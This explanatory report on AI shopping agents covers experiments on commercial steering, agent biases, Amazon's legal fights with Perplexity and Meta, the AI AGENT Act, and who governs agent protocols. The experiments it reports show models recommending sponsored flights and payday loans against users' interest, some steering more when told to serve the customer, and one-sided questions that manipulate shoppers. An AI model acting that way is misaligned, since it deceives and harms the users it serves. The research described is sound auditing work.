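The weight on the user's interest is β, and the weight on the company's is γ. The remaining term, α, measures how much a model favours the sponsor regardless of the amounts involved. Almost all the models had a moderate to high α. Most also took the user's wealth into account, but they responded less consistently to the size of the commission. Some may already have favoured the sponsor so often that a higher commission could make little difference.

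These models therefore behaved more like an agent that gives any sponsor a fixed bonus than like the agent in the shoe example. If that bonus were worth more than $50, the agent would buy pair C even for a one-cent commission, so capping commission rates would not necessarily prevent steering.

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objected that the models had merely followed instructions, that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, and that nobody had asked them about sponsorship. The objection about price is weak because the flights had comparable schedules. The objection about instructions is partly right, since the experiment doesn't show that any company gives its agent such instructions. But the instruction left the decision to the model, and the models differed widely in their responses.

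The models also didn't always follow clear instructions. When Wu and colleagues told them to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. An operator that wants a loyal agent would be unwise to rely on such an instruction without testing it.

### What a user can do about it

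*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test on ten open models, most of them newer, and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. With the same request, the rate for the two OpenAI models fell from 53% to zero.

This helps a user who is choosing a flight in a chat and knows that it is worth asking for a table. It helps less if the user has left the agent to buy alone, or if the operator removed the cheaper flight before the model could read about it.

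Another test had no cheaper option to put in the table. A user described being in financial distress, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer small loans at very high interest. The two OpenAI models promoted such loans in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues counted keywords, so a warning against payday loans would also have counted as promotion. They found such miscounts to be rare in a check of 30 replies, a small sample.

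Their first attempt to repeat the flight test also shows how easily such measurements can go wrong. It put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 4.7%, because the model grading the answers often ran out of space before giving a verdict.

### Steering through questions

An operator can also steer a user without altering how products are recommended. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) had gpt-6-sol, a newer OpenAI model, ask a simulated shopper one question. A separate program then recommended one of two products based on the shopper's answer and the products themselves. It had no information about which product was sponsored.

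In Li's example, one pair of headphones is much more comfortable, another is much better in some other respect, and both have the same battery life. If the agent asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, a shopper who cares most about the quality the question left out may truthfully answer "comfort". The agent then recommends the comfortable pair, which is the wrong one for that shopper, even though λ is zero at that step.

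Li compared three ways of choosing the question in 40 cases:

| Instruction to the model that asks | Sponsored product recommended |
|---|---|
| Ask a useful, neutral question | 40% |
| The platform benefits from one product, but remain helpful | 40% |
| Ask about the sponsor's strength and omit the rival's | 70% |

The explicit instruction made the result worse for the shopper in 12 of the 40 cases and better in none, while the mild instruction changed nothing. The model could influence only the question here, not the recommendation, so newer models may still be affected by the mild instructions in Wu's experiment. Li's cases are also simple, with two products and invented preferences.

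Li had another model judge whether the recommendations fitted the visible evidence. It approved all 20 that it checked from conversations with a one-sided question, including five that were clearly bad for the shopper. A separate check of the questions found the omission every time. An auditor would therefore need the whole conversation as well as the final choice.

Real people also respond to sales talk from a chatbot. Li summarises two experiments with 2,012 participants, in which many more people chose sponsored e-books when a chatbot actively promoted them than when the books had ordinary placement in search results. It is less clear that the promotion harmed them, because the results did not differ significantly between the two groups when participants could swap their book for a dollar.

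### Biases nobody ordered

Agents also favour some products without being told to. In experiments on tool choice, they strongly preferred whichever tool came first in a list, and they have shown similar habits in shopping experiments.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) measured how a product's position, labels, price and ratings affected an agent's choice in a simulated shop. For one model in August 2025, a place in the top row was estimated to raise a product's odds of being chosen by about 40%. By September the effect had grown to over 90%. An "Overall Pick" badge from the shop multiplied the odds by almost seven in August, so a product with the badge could cost more than twice as much as an otherwise identical one and still be equally likely to be chosen.

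A "sponsored" label lowered a product's odds of being chosen by roughly a fifth to a quarter. This suggests the model was somewhat biased against labelled advertising, which is good for users but gives sellers a reason to avoid the label. Pouryousef and colleagues report that in another experiment, the label deterred agents less when their instructions said they worked for a booking platform.

Instructions can reduce these biases too. When the researchers told the same model to ignore position and prioritise price, the badge raised a product's odds by only about a third, and placement in the top row slightly lowered them.

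Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that AI agents look at more products than human shoppers do but are least likely to look at those in the middle of a list. Position affected the final choice mainly when the agents used little reasoning. The operator decides how much reasoning to pay for, so even a subscription service could leave its users with a biased agent to save money.

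Well-known brands also have an advantage. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested three commercial models on skincare products and found that when all the products had the same specifications, the models recommended the well-known brands every time. A human shopper might do the same, and a familiar brand can be a reasonable guide to quality when there is no other information. But a new company with an equally good cream would get no recommendations.

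An operator can make money from these biases without instructing the model to favour a sponsor. If the model prefers the top row, the operator can sell the top row. The model's instructions would still appear to serve the user, and if anyone complained, the operator could blame a known weakness of language models.

To tell whether an agent picks a shop for its list position or its commission, a tester can change one at a time. If the agent keeps buying from the first shop when another shop pays the commission, it has a position bias. If it keeps buying from the shop that pays the commission when the tester shuffles the list, someone has built the commission into the choice. An operator could run this test in an afternoon, but an outsider usually can't change the list or the commission.

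### Live products and operators' promises

In nearly all these experiments, researchers invented the offers and wrote the instructions. Some researchers tried to make the setting more realistic. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), for instance, simulates a whole market in which customers' agents search for businesses, question them, negotiate and pay, but the customers and businesses are still synthetic. Such tests can show that a model will favour a sponsor, but not how often operators ask for this or whether their other safeguards would stop it. None of the experiments described here involved a purchase through a live shopping agent such as Alexa for Shopping.

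Emma Lurie and three colleagues audited ChatGPT's live advertising, in the only audit of ads in a working chatbot that Pouryousef and colleagues knew of. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, Lurie's team created 91 simulated accounts, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. The ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers, as OpenAI had promised. Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads, with the odds falling by about 2% for each additional $1,000 of median household income. The researchers could not explain why, and they did not test whether ChatGPT's answers favoured the advertisers.

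OpenAI's most important promise about advertising is that ChatGPT's answers "remain independent and unbiased" (OpenAI, 2026). Anyone with an account can check whether an ad has a label, but independence is much harder to check. An outsider could count how often ChatGPT recommends a brand before and after the brand starts to advertise there. But companies often begin advertising when they launch a product, and the new reviews and news reports could change the answers on their own. A better test would be to send the same requests with the advertiser's campaign randomly switched on or off, but only OpenAI could let an auditor do that.

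The wording of a promise can also leave room for revenue. In 2025, OpenAI could truthfully call its product results unsponsored and still count in-chat checkout in a merchant's favour, because no merchant had to pay for a higher position.

Testers could also use many accounts to request the same goods from Alexa for Shopping, then compare its choices with prices elsewhere. Regularly passing over cheaper, equally good offers would be evidence of a problem. To find out whether Amazon's revenue was the reason, testers would need to know what Amazon earned from each offer.

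## Whether platforms can shut out software that works for the user

An agent can refuse all commissions and compare every offer, but it can't buy from a shop that blocks it. Amazon began blocking Meta's agent Muse from its store in September 2026. Companies resisted software that acts for users long before agents existed, and the histories of ad blockers and spam filters show how two such conflicts turned out.

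### Ad blockers

An ad blocker is usually a browser extension, a small program that a user adds to the browser. It uses a filter list to cancel the browser's requests to known advertising servers and hide the ad spaces that remain on the page. In the usual format, the line `||ads.example^` blocks requests to one server, and `##.banner` hides every part of a page that the page's designer labelled "banner".

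Volunteers maintain the most widely used list, EasyList. Anyone can read it, propose a change, or copy it and run a different version. Gamba and colleagues cite an estimate that one blocker, Adblock Plus, had about 100 million users by the late 2010s.

Some websites tried to shut these users out. About 6–7% of high-traffic sites ran scripts to detect ad blockers, for instance by planting a fake ad and checking whether it disappeared. The volunteers wrote new rules to defeat the scripts. Experiments at Forbes suggest that shutting these readers out was bad for business. Engagement fell when the site demanded that they switch off their blockers, especially among less loyal readers, while less intrusive ads kept more of the audience.

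The companies behind the blockers and browsers had more lasting influence. In 2011 Eyeo, which makes Adblock Plus, introduced the Acceptable Ads programme. The blocker began to let ads through by default if they met rules on size, placement, animation and labelling, and larger advertisers paid Eyeo a fee to take part. German courts upheld both the blocking and the fees. Eyeo was now earning money from the companies whose ads its users had installed the program to avoid, though it could argue that websites need some income. Raymond Hill rejected the programme for his own blocker, uBlock Origin, and let each user choose the filter lists and exceptions.

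Google then changed what extensions could do in Chrome. Under the old rules, an extension could use an interface called `webRequest`. Whenever a page tried to load something, Chrome passed the request to the extension, which ran its own code and could let the request through, change it or cancel it. Manifest V3, which Google announced in 2019 and enforced step by step over the following years, replaced this with `declarativeNetRequest`. The extension now has to hand over its rules in advance:

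```json
{
  "id": 1,
  "action": { "type": "block" },
  "condition": { "urlFilter": "||ads.example^" }
}
```

Chrome applies the rules itself and limits their number and complexity. A blocker can still stop requests to a known ad server, but it can no longer examine each request and decide in its own code. Firefox kept the old interface, so uBlock Origin still works fully there. Brave, a browser that shares most of its code with Chrome, applies the community lists without an extension. Developers disagree about how much blocking Chrome's users lost in practice.

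Google said the change would make Chrome safer and faster. An extension that can read and alter every request can also steal passwords. The filter lists had also grown unwieldy. About 90% of EasyList's blocking rules went unused in typical browsing, and mistakes in the list could last for weeks or months. These are serious reasons, but Google also sells more advertising than anyone else, and Firefox was able to keep the old interface. Since 2019 Chrome has also blocked the most annoying ads itself, following standards from the Coalition for Better Ads, an industry group that Google co-founded. The group gave no formal seat to consumer organisations or to the people who maintain the filter lists.

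### Spam filters

The original email protocol had no way to verify a sender. In the 1990s, people who ran mail servers began to share blocklists of network addresses that sent spam. Spamhaus and SpamCop kept the best-known lists. Their criteria were fairly open, any mail server could use the lists, and a blocked sender could argue for removal. But some lists blocked whole ranges of addresses, which cut off regions or providers along with the spammers.

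From the mid-2000s, spammers sent their mail through networks of hijacked home computers, and blocklists worked poorly against it. Classifiers, programs that learn to recognise spam from large numbers of messages, worked better. The largest collections of messages belonged to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, which do not tell senders why a message was not delivered. The main industry forum on spam, M3AAWG, restricts its membership and keeps its proceedings private.

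Most people gained from this, because far less spam reaches their inboxes. But a small organisation whose newsletter keeps landing in spam folders can no longer look up the rule and argue against it in public. Email is still an open protocol that lets anyone run a mail server, yet a few large companies now in effect decide whose mail people see.

### Three conditions for keeping influence

Gamba and colleagues compared these two histories with those of recommender systems and automated investment advisers. They concluded that users can keep an organised influence over such software only under three conditions:

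1. **Public observability.** People can do the necessary work with information that they can get without the platform's help, as volunteers can when they identify ad servers.
2. **Independent infrastructure.** They can put that knowledge to use on software or machines that the platform does not control.
3. **Governance open to challenge.** Someone whom a decision affects has a formal way to contest it.

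Ad blocking met all three conditions at first. Manifest V3 weakened the second in Chrome, but Firefox still provides it. Spam filtering stopped meeting the first condition when good filtering began to require data that only the largest providers had, and it then stopped meeting the other two. Recommender systems on the big platforms never met any of the three.

A simpler explanation for the spam case is that better classifiers beat the spammers, and for ad blocking, that Google made extensions safer and faster. Gamba and colleagues accept that such accounts may explain particular moments, but argue that they don't explain why the channels for organised challenge disappeared too. They also concede that their cases cannot settle whether better spam filtering required losing those channels. The evidence from ad blocking is stronger because the same lists from the same volunteers work fully in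 one browser and only partly in another, so the browser must cause the difference. With spam, the attackers, methods and institutions all changed during the same years.

The researchers also chose only four cases, all from the United States and Europe. They name evidence that would count against their theory, such as a field where users easily regained influence after losing it on all three counts, but they did not search systematically for such evidence.

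Agents might make independent infrastructure cheaper. Gamba and colleagues ask whether an ordinary user could have an agent build and maintain a personal browser that allows ad blocking, as Firefox does. Maintaining a browser used to take a large team, but agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Still, a personal browser won't help its owner at an online shop that blocks it.

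### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant. When a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, according to the opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The assistant works in the user's own browser, with the user signed in.

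Browsers normally identify themselves to websites in a line called the user-agent string. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant in its Comet browser. Amazon told Engadget that Perplexity had agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents, then broke that agreement and disguised the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser.

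Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Both laws concern unauthorised access to computers, so the dispute was about whose permission counted. In March 2026, district judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. According to FindLaw, she reasoned that Perplexity had the users' permission to enter their accounts but needed Amazon's as well.

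The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the ban and then overturned it on 4 August. It held that when a user sends the assistant to Amazon, the user, not Perplexity, has "accessed" Amazon's computers (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung had suggested another analogy, in which the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity walks in. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," Tung added, according to a report on Stockopedia.

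The court also thought a ban would "impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Civil liberties groups such as the ACLU had supported Perplexity, and so had the browser maker Mozilla, which joined the EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). But Retail Insight Network reports that the judges limited their ruling to the facts before them and set no general rule for agents.

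Amazon asked for a rehearing by the full court, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court, where the case continues. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges and relies on contract law instead of hacking law (Constantin 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

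This change may matter more than the August ruling. Shoppers accept Amazon's Conditions of Use when they open an account. If the user is the one who visits the store, the user is bound by those conditions, including any that forbid agents. Perplexity's successful argument about access therefore doesn't defeat the contract claim, and Amazon could even use it to bring that claim against its own customers.

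### Site terms and the block on Muse

The weekend before it amended the complaint, Amazon used the same conditions against Meta. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon began seeing a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the terms they had agreed to. Meta had declined a request to take Amazon out of Muse. Amazon told GeekWire that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, because it uses them from secure storage. The headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) suggests that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

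The Ninth Circuit's decision made one law hard to use against agents, but it did not give them a right to access platforms. Amazon can still recognise an agent and refuse to serve it, and no court has ordered it to stop doing so.

eBay makes a similar distinction in its terms. In early 2026, it rewrote its user agreement to ban agents that place orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission. Terms like these can keep out thieves, but they also let a site admit an agent that pays for access and refuse one that doesn't.

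### Why platforms want to refuse agents

Fraud is the most obvious reason for platforms to block outside agents. A program that signs in to someone's account and orders goods may belong to the customer or to a thief, and the shop may be unable to tell which. The danger is greater when an operator stores many people's login details in one place. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that requiring platforms to admit outside agents may also give attackers more ways in.

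**Server load** can grow quickly because agents can repeat the same request indefinitely. If a million people told their agents to watch the price of a pair of shoes and each agent checked once a minute, the shop would receive almost 17,000 requests a second, hardly any of which would lead to a sale. The shop can limit how often each agent checks, or charge for heavy use.

Existing law on unauthorised payments was written with people in mind, so nobody can be sure who would bear the loss when an agent makes a purchase its user didn't want. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than expected. The user may want a refund from the hotel, which did nothing wrong.

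The last reason is the **customer relationship**. Amazon complains that agents bypass its personalised pages and so show people products that aren't based on their shopping history. Perplexity argued that Amazon was mainly worried about shoppers seeing fewer ads. Amazon denied this, citing a "degraded shopping experience". Both concerns could be real, since the same pages contain recommendations and advertising.

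Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison suits Muse better than Comet, whose assistant works inside the customer's browser. But it raises a fair concern for smaller shops. If a few agent operators came between shops and all their customers, they could demand commissions as app stores do, and shops that could not refuse them would have little bargaining power. Amazon's own "Buy for Me" raises the same issue for the websites it buys from.

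Fraud and server load justify checks and limits, which a shop can apply equally to every agent, but not refusing an agent that passes the checks. By contrast, the commercial objection applies to every outside agent, however well it behaves, and is strongest for a platform that sells advertising or has its own agent.

### What a signature proves

A shop can apply such checks only if it knows which agent it is dealing with. A user-agent string is no help, since any program can copy it. Web Bot Auth, a set of IETF drafts, replaces it with a cryptographic signature. The operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at a fixed address on its website. The agent then adds lines like these to each request, here in simplified form:

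```
Signature-Agent: "https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
  created=1796428800;expires=1796429100;
  keyid="k7Qd...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0SqOwHdyHr9...:
```

The shop fetches the public key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the request came from someone who holds agent.example's private key. The signature covers the shop's address and expires after five minutes, so a thief who copies it cannot use it at another shop or the next day.

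Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses the same kind of signature. It adds a label showing whether the agent is browsing or paying, and can pass on details that help the shop recognise the customer. Visa vets the operators and publishes their keys, so a shop can rely on Visa's judgement instead of investigating every operator.

The signature above identifies the operator but contains nothing about a user. To prove authority, the agent needs a second record, in which the user has named the agent's key and what it may do. AP2's open mandates work this way for payments. A site can use the same mathematics for two very different rules:

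| | Proof of a user's authority | List of approved companies |
|---|---|---|
| What the site checks | Whether the user authorised this agent | Whether the operator's key is on the list |
| Who can grant access | The user | Whoever keeps the list |
| An agent that someone runs at home | Gets in with its owner's authorisation | Stays out unless the list includes it |
| How access ends | The user withdraws permission | The list's keeper removes the operator |

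A shop may sensibly want both, since a user can be tricked into authorising a malicious agent. But if shops rely only on the list, whoever keeps it gains power similar to what code signing gave Apple over apps. Email again shows the risk. Its authentication standards made forgery harder by letting a server prove that it may send mail for a particular domain. Gamba and colleagues note that the same proof also gave the large providers a new basis for rating senders. The standards did not require anyone to distrust small senders, but small senders now struggle to reach inboxes even when they can prove who they are.

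Signatures also don't solve the problem behind Perplexity's case. If a site blocks agents that identify themselves, even an honest operator has a reason to disguise its agent as a human visitor, which gives the site more reason to distrust all agents. An operator can safely sign its requests only if the site isn't allowed to refuse them merely because they come from an agent.

### The AI AGENT Act

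Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a law that would let users of large platforms appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, post and change account settings for them "on the same terms as a user". The discussion draft of June 2026, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026), covers platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month. The agent would get no greater access than its user.

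The platform would have to maintain an interface for such agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. If it gave its own agent access, it would have to offer competitors equivalent access. It could charge for heavy use, but only in proportion to its costs and risks, and an operator could ask the FTC to review the fee. The draft also prohibits changes to an interface that have "the purpose, or substantial effect" of unreasonably undermining access. Under such a rule, a company in Google's position with Manifest V3 could not defend the change solely by showing that it had good intentions.

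A platform could still set security standards, which it would have to file with the FTC for publication. If it refused an agent for failing them, it would have to give its reasons and allow time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The operator could then appeal to the FTC. The platform could also turn away agents that repeatedly facilitate fraud, that have lost their user's consent, or whose operators have not registered.

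In return, agents would owe their users duties that no contract could waive. An agent could not:

- act for its own benefit to the user's detriment
- go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations
- use the user's data for advertising, profiling or sale
- hand its authority to another agent without the user's specific permission

It would also have to act with ordinary care and keep real-time records of its actions for the user. It would break the first duty if it chose a $149 pair of shoes for the commission when a $99 pair would suit the user equally well. According to the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office, operators might still earn commissions through affiliate links as long as they don't put their own interests above the consumer's. But the draft requires records only of actions taken, so the user's record could show the $149 purchase and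 omit the $99 offer.

The FTC's registry would be a list of approved operators, though its criteria would be public and operators could appeal. The draft counts people who run an agent only for personal use as providers, so they would have to register too. The FTC could keep the burden small by letting providers register by vouching for themselves. It could also recognise independent bodies to certify agents, provided that no single operator or platform owned them or supplied most of their revenue.

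The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have 180 days to identify open protocols for this access, or write model standards where none exist. The draft has separate entries for credentials that prove a user's delegation and for checks on an agent's identity and registration, so NIST would have to cover both columns of the table above.

It is unclear whether the bill would help Comet's assistant. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill has agents enter through a separate "door" and doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser. A platform might then argue that agents may use only that door.

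### Criticism and current status

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, the law professor Ellen Goodman (2026) supports the bill's aims but doubts that anyone can yet enforce its duties. She writes that there are no reliable records of why an agent did something, and that when several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to one of them. Her objection is strong for judging a single purchase but weaker for tests that vary the commission over many purchases, because these can detect steering without a record of the agent's reasons.

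Goodman also asks how an agent would know what its user wants. People care about price, quality, status and ethics, which often conflict, and they may not have told the agent which matters most. An operator that favoured its partners could claim that the agent had misread the user's taste. A court could reject that excuse more easily if the choice was between identical shoes than if it was between different hotels.

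Goodman also thinks the bill may assume more independence than the FTC now has, particularly for the registry. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. An administration that disliked an operator could therefore put pressure on the agency that decides whether that operator's agents may enter every large platform. Goodman adds that the bill is about commerce, so platforms could still favour themselves in other areas, such as which posts they promote.

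These objections don't justify leaving access entirely to the platforms. Goodman argues that legal requirements can push companies to develop better auditing. The US communications regulator set some precedent for opening a closed network by law in 1968, when its Carterfone decision made telephone companies let customers attach their own devices. The European Union has found it harder to enforce similar duties on Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act.

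Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026 as part of a package of AI legislation. It is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee as S. 5051, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire, and a senator would have to reintroduce it.

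## Who writes the standards for agents

Under Senator Warner's bill, NIST would look for existing open protocols before writing its own. Companies control all the main candidates, and most of these companies run agents, sell through them or process their payments. A consumer group that wanted a standard field for commissions would have to convince people whose employers may pay or collect those commissions.

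A Tech Council reviews proposed changes to UCP. Google, Shopify, Etsy, Target and Wayfair founded it, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined in April 2026, according to Universal Commerce Protocol (2026). After that, Google and Shopify each held four of the 16 seats, together as many as the other eight companies combined. The members won't always agree, because Target pays to win customers and Google charges for bringing them, but none of them represents buyers. Vidhya Srinivasan, who runs both Google's advertising business and its commerce business, commented on the expansion for Google.

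AP2 went to the FIDO Alliance's payments group, whose chairs come from Mastercard and Visa. The Alliance also set up a group on how agents prove whom they act for (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Its chairs come from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and its vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. ACP appears to have no standards body separate from its three creators, OpenAI, Stripe and Meta.

| Protocol | Body | Who decides | How outsiders take part | Are users represented? |
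|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), plus MCP's own maintainers | Two lead and six core maintainers | Anyone can propose a change | No reserved seat; a charity joined AAIF's board in September |
| ACP | None | The companies that created it | Through its public code repository | No |
| UCP | Tech Council | Ten companies | Through its public code repository | No |
| AP2 | FIDO Alliance | Members of the payments group | By joining FIDO | No reserved seat |
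| x402 | x402 Foundation | Companies; Coinbase and Cloudflare started it | Through its public code repository | No reserved seat |

The same names recur across these bodies. Amazon has a seat on UCP's council and a vice-chair at FIDO. An employee of its cloud division, AWS, chairs AAIF's board. Another AWS employee, Clare Liguori, became a core maintainer of MCP in April (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Amazon therefore helps write the rules for agents while also blocking Meta's agent from Amazon's store.

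### What a seat on AAIF's board costs

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) sells membership in tiers. In April, its *Members* page listed these fees for companies that already belonged to the Linux Foundation. Bucknall and colleagues worked out from the charters what members in each tier get.

| Tier | Fee | Governing Board | Technical Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000, closed to new members | One seat each | One seat each |
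| Gold | $200,000 | One shared seat | None |
| Silver | $5,000–75,000, depending on staff numbers | None | None |
| Associate (approved non-profits, universities, public bodies) | Free | None | None |

The eight Platinum members are Anthropic, AWS, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They have been members since the foundation started in December 2025, and the charter caps the tier at eight, so a ninth company cannot buy a place. The board controls the budget and reviews new projects. The Technical Committee oversees technical direction. Its chair is from Anthropic and its co-chair is from Microsoft.

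The charter also sets a three-year "startup period", during which any Platinum member that contributed a project can veto charter changes, new policies, additional projects or a higher cap. Bucknall and colleagues name Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies with this power. They found neither the cap nor the startup period in the two other Linux Foundation bodies they compared, the PyTorch Foundation and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which houses software for running programs in data centres.

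PyTorch and the CNCF also share board seats more widely than AAIF does. At both, Silver members get one seat for every ten Silver members, up to three. PyTorch's board also has a seat for Associates, and the CNCF's has two for programmers elected from its projects. The CNCF's charter lists neutrality as a value and rejects "pay-to-play" decisions. It also provides a separate board for organisations that use the software but don't sell it. AAIF has no equivalent, though these "end users" are mostly companies rather than individual consumers.

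AAIF is open in other ways. Nalley (2026), the AWS employee who chairs the board, pointed out in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that anyone can watch the Technical Committee's fortnightly meetings. Members of every tier can also join AAIF's working groups, one of which covers agentic commerce. A consumer organisation could therefore become an Associate for free, if AAIF approved it, and argue in that group for a commission field, though it could not vote on the result.

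Gamba and colleagues object that user organisations and public-interest groups have no formal standing at AAIF. That has changed slightly since September, when the Gates Foundation became the first charity to join and its adviser Matt Vasey took a board seat. According to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes the Gates Foundation*, the charity will speak for underserved communities and low-income countries. It joined as a Gold member, a tier to which the charter gives one seat. Shopify's Zhong Wu held that seat in July, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board*, and the announcement did not specify whether Vasey replaced Wu or got an additional seat. Either way, the eight Platinum companies can outvote Vasey, and the charter would not require his successor to come from a charity.

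By October, AAIF had 305 members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The newest Associates included Mozilla and NIST, so the US government's standards agency is now a non-voting member. AAIF now also hosts more of the technology that agents use. Bucknall and colleagues counted six projects, including A2A, and EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* reported four more on 22 October.

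### How a change to MCP gets approved

MCP's maintainers, not AAIF's board, decide what goes into the protocol. A consumer organisation that wanted an optional commission field would post a proposal on GitHub and look for a maintainer to sponsor it (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The core maintainers, who meet every two weeks, would then vote, and either of the two lead maintainers could veto the result.

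Core maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) join by invitation. MCP holds no elections, so the organisation could not run for a place among the maintainers. The lead maintainers, currently David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, keep the role for life unless they give it up, as MCP's co-inventor Justin Spahr-Summers did. MCP's governance rules use the open-source term for such a person, "benevolent dictator for life".

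Bucknall and colleagues write that only two people could decide to make this system more accountable. The current rules concentrate that power a little less. Only lead maintainers can propose an amendment, but two-thirds of the core maintainers and a company within the Linux Foundation must approve it. The leads count as core maintainers, so an amendment needs six of eight votes. However, a lead maintainer acting alone can appoint or remove core maintainers, so their approval is a weak check on a determined lead.

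The group that governs MCP admits people as individuals and reserves no seats for companies. Model Context Protocol proposed this rule to "prevent capture by any single organization". No single company has captured the group, but all its current members work for AAIF's eight Platinum companies. Bucknall and colleagues do not accuse them of abusing their position, but warn that maintainers could favour their employers' products or refuse a useful feature that would cost their employers money. A commission field would be such a feature for any employer whose agents earn commissions.

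### How the IETF chooses its leaders

The IETF, which tried to restrict third-party cookies in 1997, has no members. Anyone can join a working group for free by signing up to its mailing list. The groups make decisions by "rough consensus" rather than by voting. People at meetings often show their support or opposition by humming, and the chair decides whether the group has reached rough consensus and dealt with the objections.

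Each year, the IETF draws ten volunteers at random from its active participants, such as people who attended three of the last five meetings. No more than two of them may work for the same employer. The ten form a committee that appoints the IETF's leaders, most of whom serve for two years. If 20 eligible participants sign a petition against a leader, a second committee is drawn in the same way and can remove that person by a three-quarters majority. A company can't buy a place on either committee or be sure that its employees will be drawn.

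In practice the IETF is less open than its rules suggest. Companies pay people to take part full-time, and critics argue that this lets business interests capture a process meant for individuals. Bucknall and colleagues cite an analysis in which the most influential 10% of contributors wrote 32–42% of the drafts between 2010 and 2019. Other critics describe a confrontational style that drives away people from non-profit organisations. The IETF has thousands of participants and the internet has billions of users, so even a perfectly fair selection of participants would not represent users.

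Open participation also didn't give the IETF the power to make companies follow its standards. Its cookie rule protected users, but Netscape and Microsoft ignored it. MCP's maintainers work for the companies that build the leading agents, so those companies are far more likely to implement what the maintainers decide. A consumer organisation might therefore get a commission field into an IETF standard more easily than into MCP, but companies might be less likely to use the field.

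### Arguments for a small group in charge

Speed is the best argument for concentrated control. In the 1980s, the European Community and companies such as IBM backed OSI, a planned alternative to TCP/IP. National delegations negotiated OSI in formal committees before anyone had built it, and every compromise made it more complicated. By the early 1990s, many of those committees were organising their work by email that ran over TCP/IP. Agent protocols also change quickly. In January 2026, seven weeks after AAIF began, MCP gained a standard way to display forms and charts inside a conversation. Nalley credits AAIF's neutral setting with bringing Anthropic and OpenAI together on this feature.

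The IETF was open to anyone, yet it moved faster than its rival OSI because it tested working software early. A small group of companies is quick mainly when its members want the same thing, as when they all wanted better displays.

MCP keeps its core group small so that the protocol has a "coherent technical vision while the project scales" (Model Context Protocol). That is a sensible reason to have few people in charge, but it doesn't justify keeping them for life. PyTorch also has a lead maintainer, but a large majority of its core maintainers can remove that person. In Kubernetes, a CNCF project, active contributors elect a seven-member steering committee to two-year terms.

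Bucknall and colleagues accept that concentrated control might help security, because a few leaders can impose a protection that nobody else wants to provide. A case from April 2026 shows that leaders don't always use this power. OX Security reported that MCP's official software kits start a local tool server by passing a command from the agent's settings straight to the operating system. An attacker who could change the settings could therefore run any program on the user's computer. One proposed fix was to start only servers with a verified description, but it would have broken every existing server of this kind. Anthropic replied that MCP relies on the settings being trustworthy, so protecting them is the job of whoever builds the agent's software. That may be the right division of responsibility, but it left the work to other developers.

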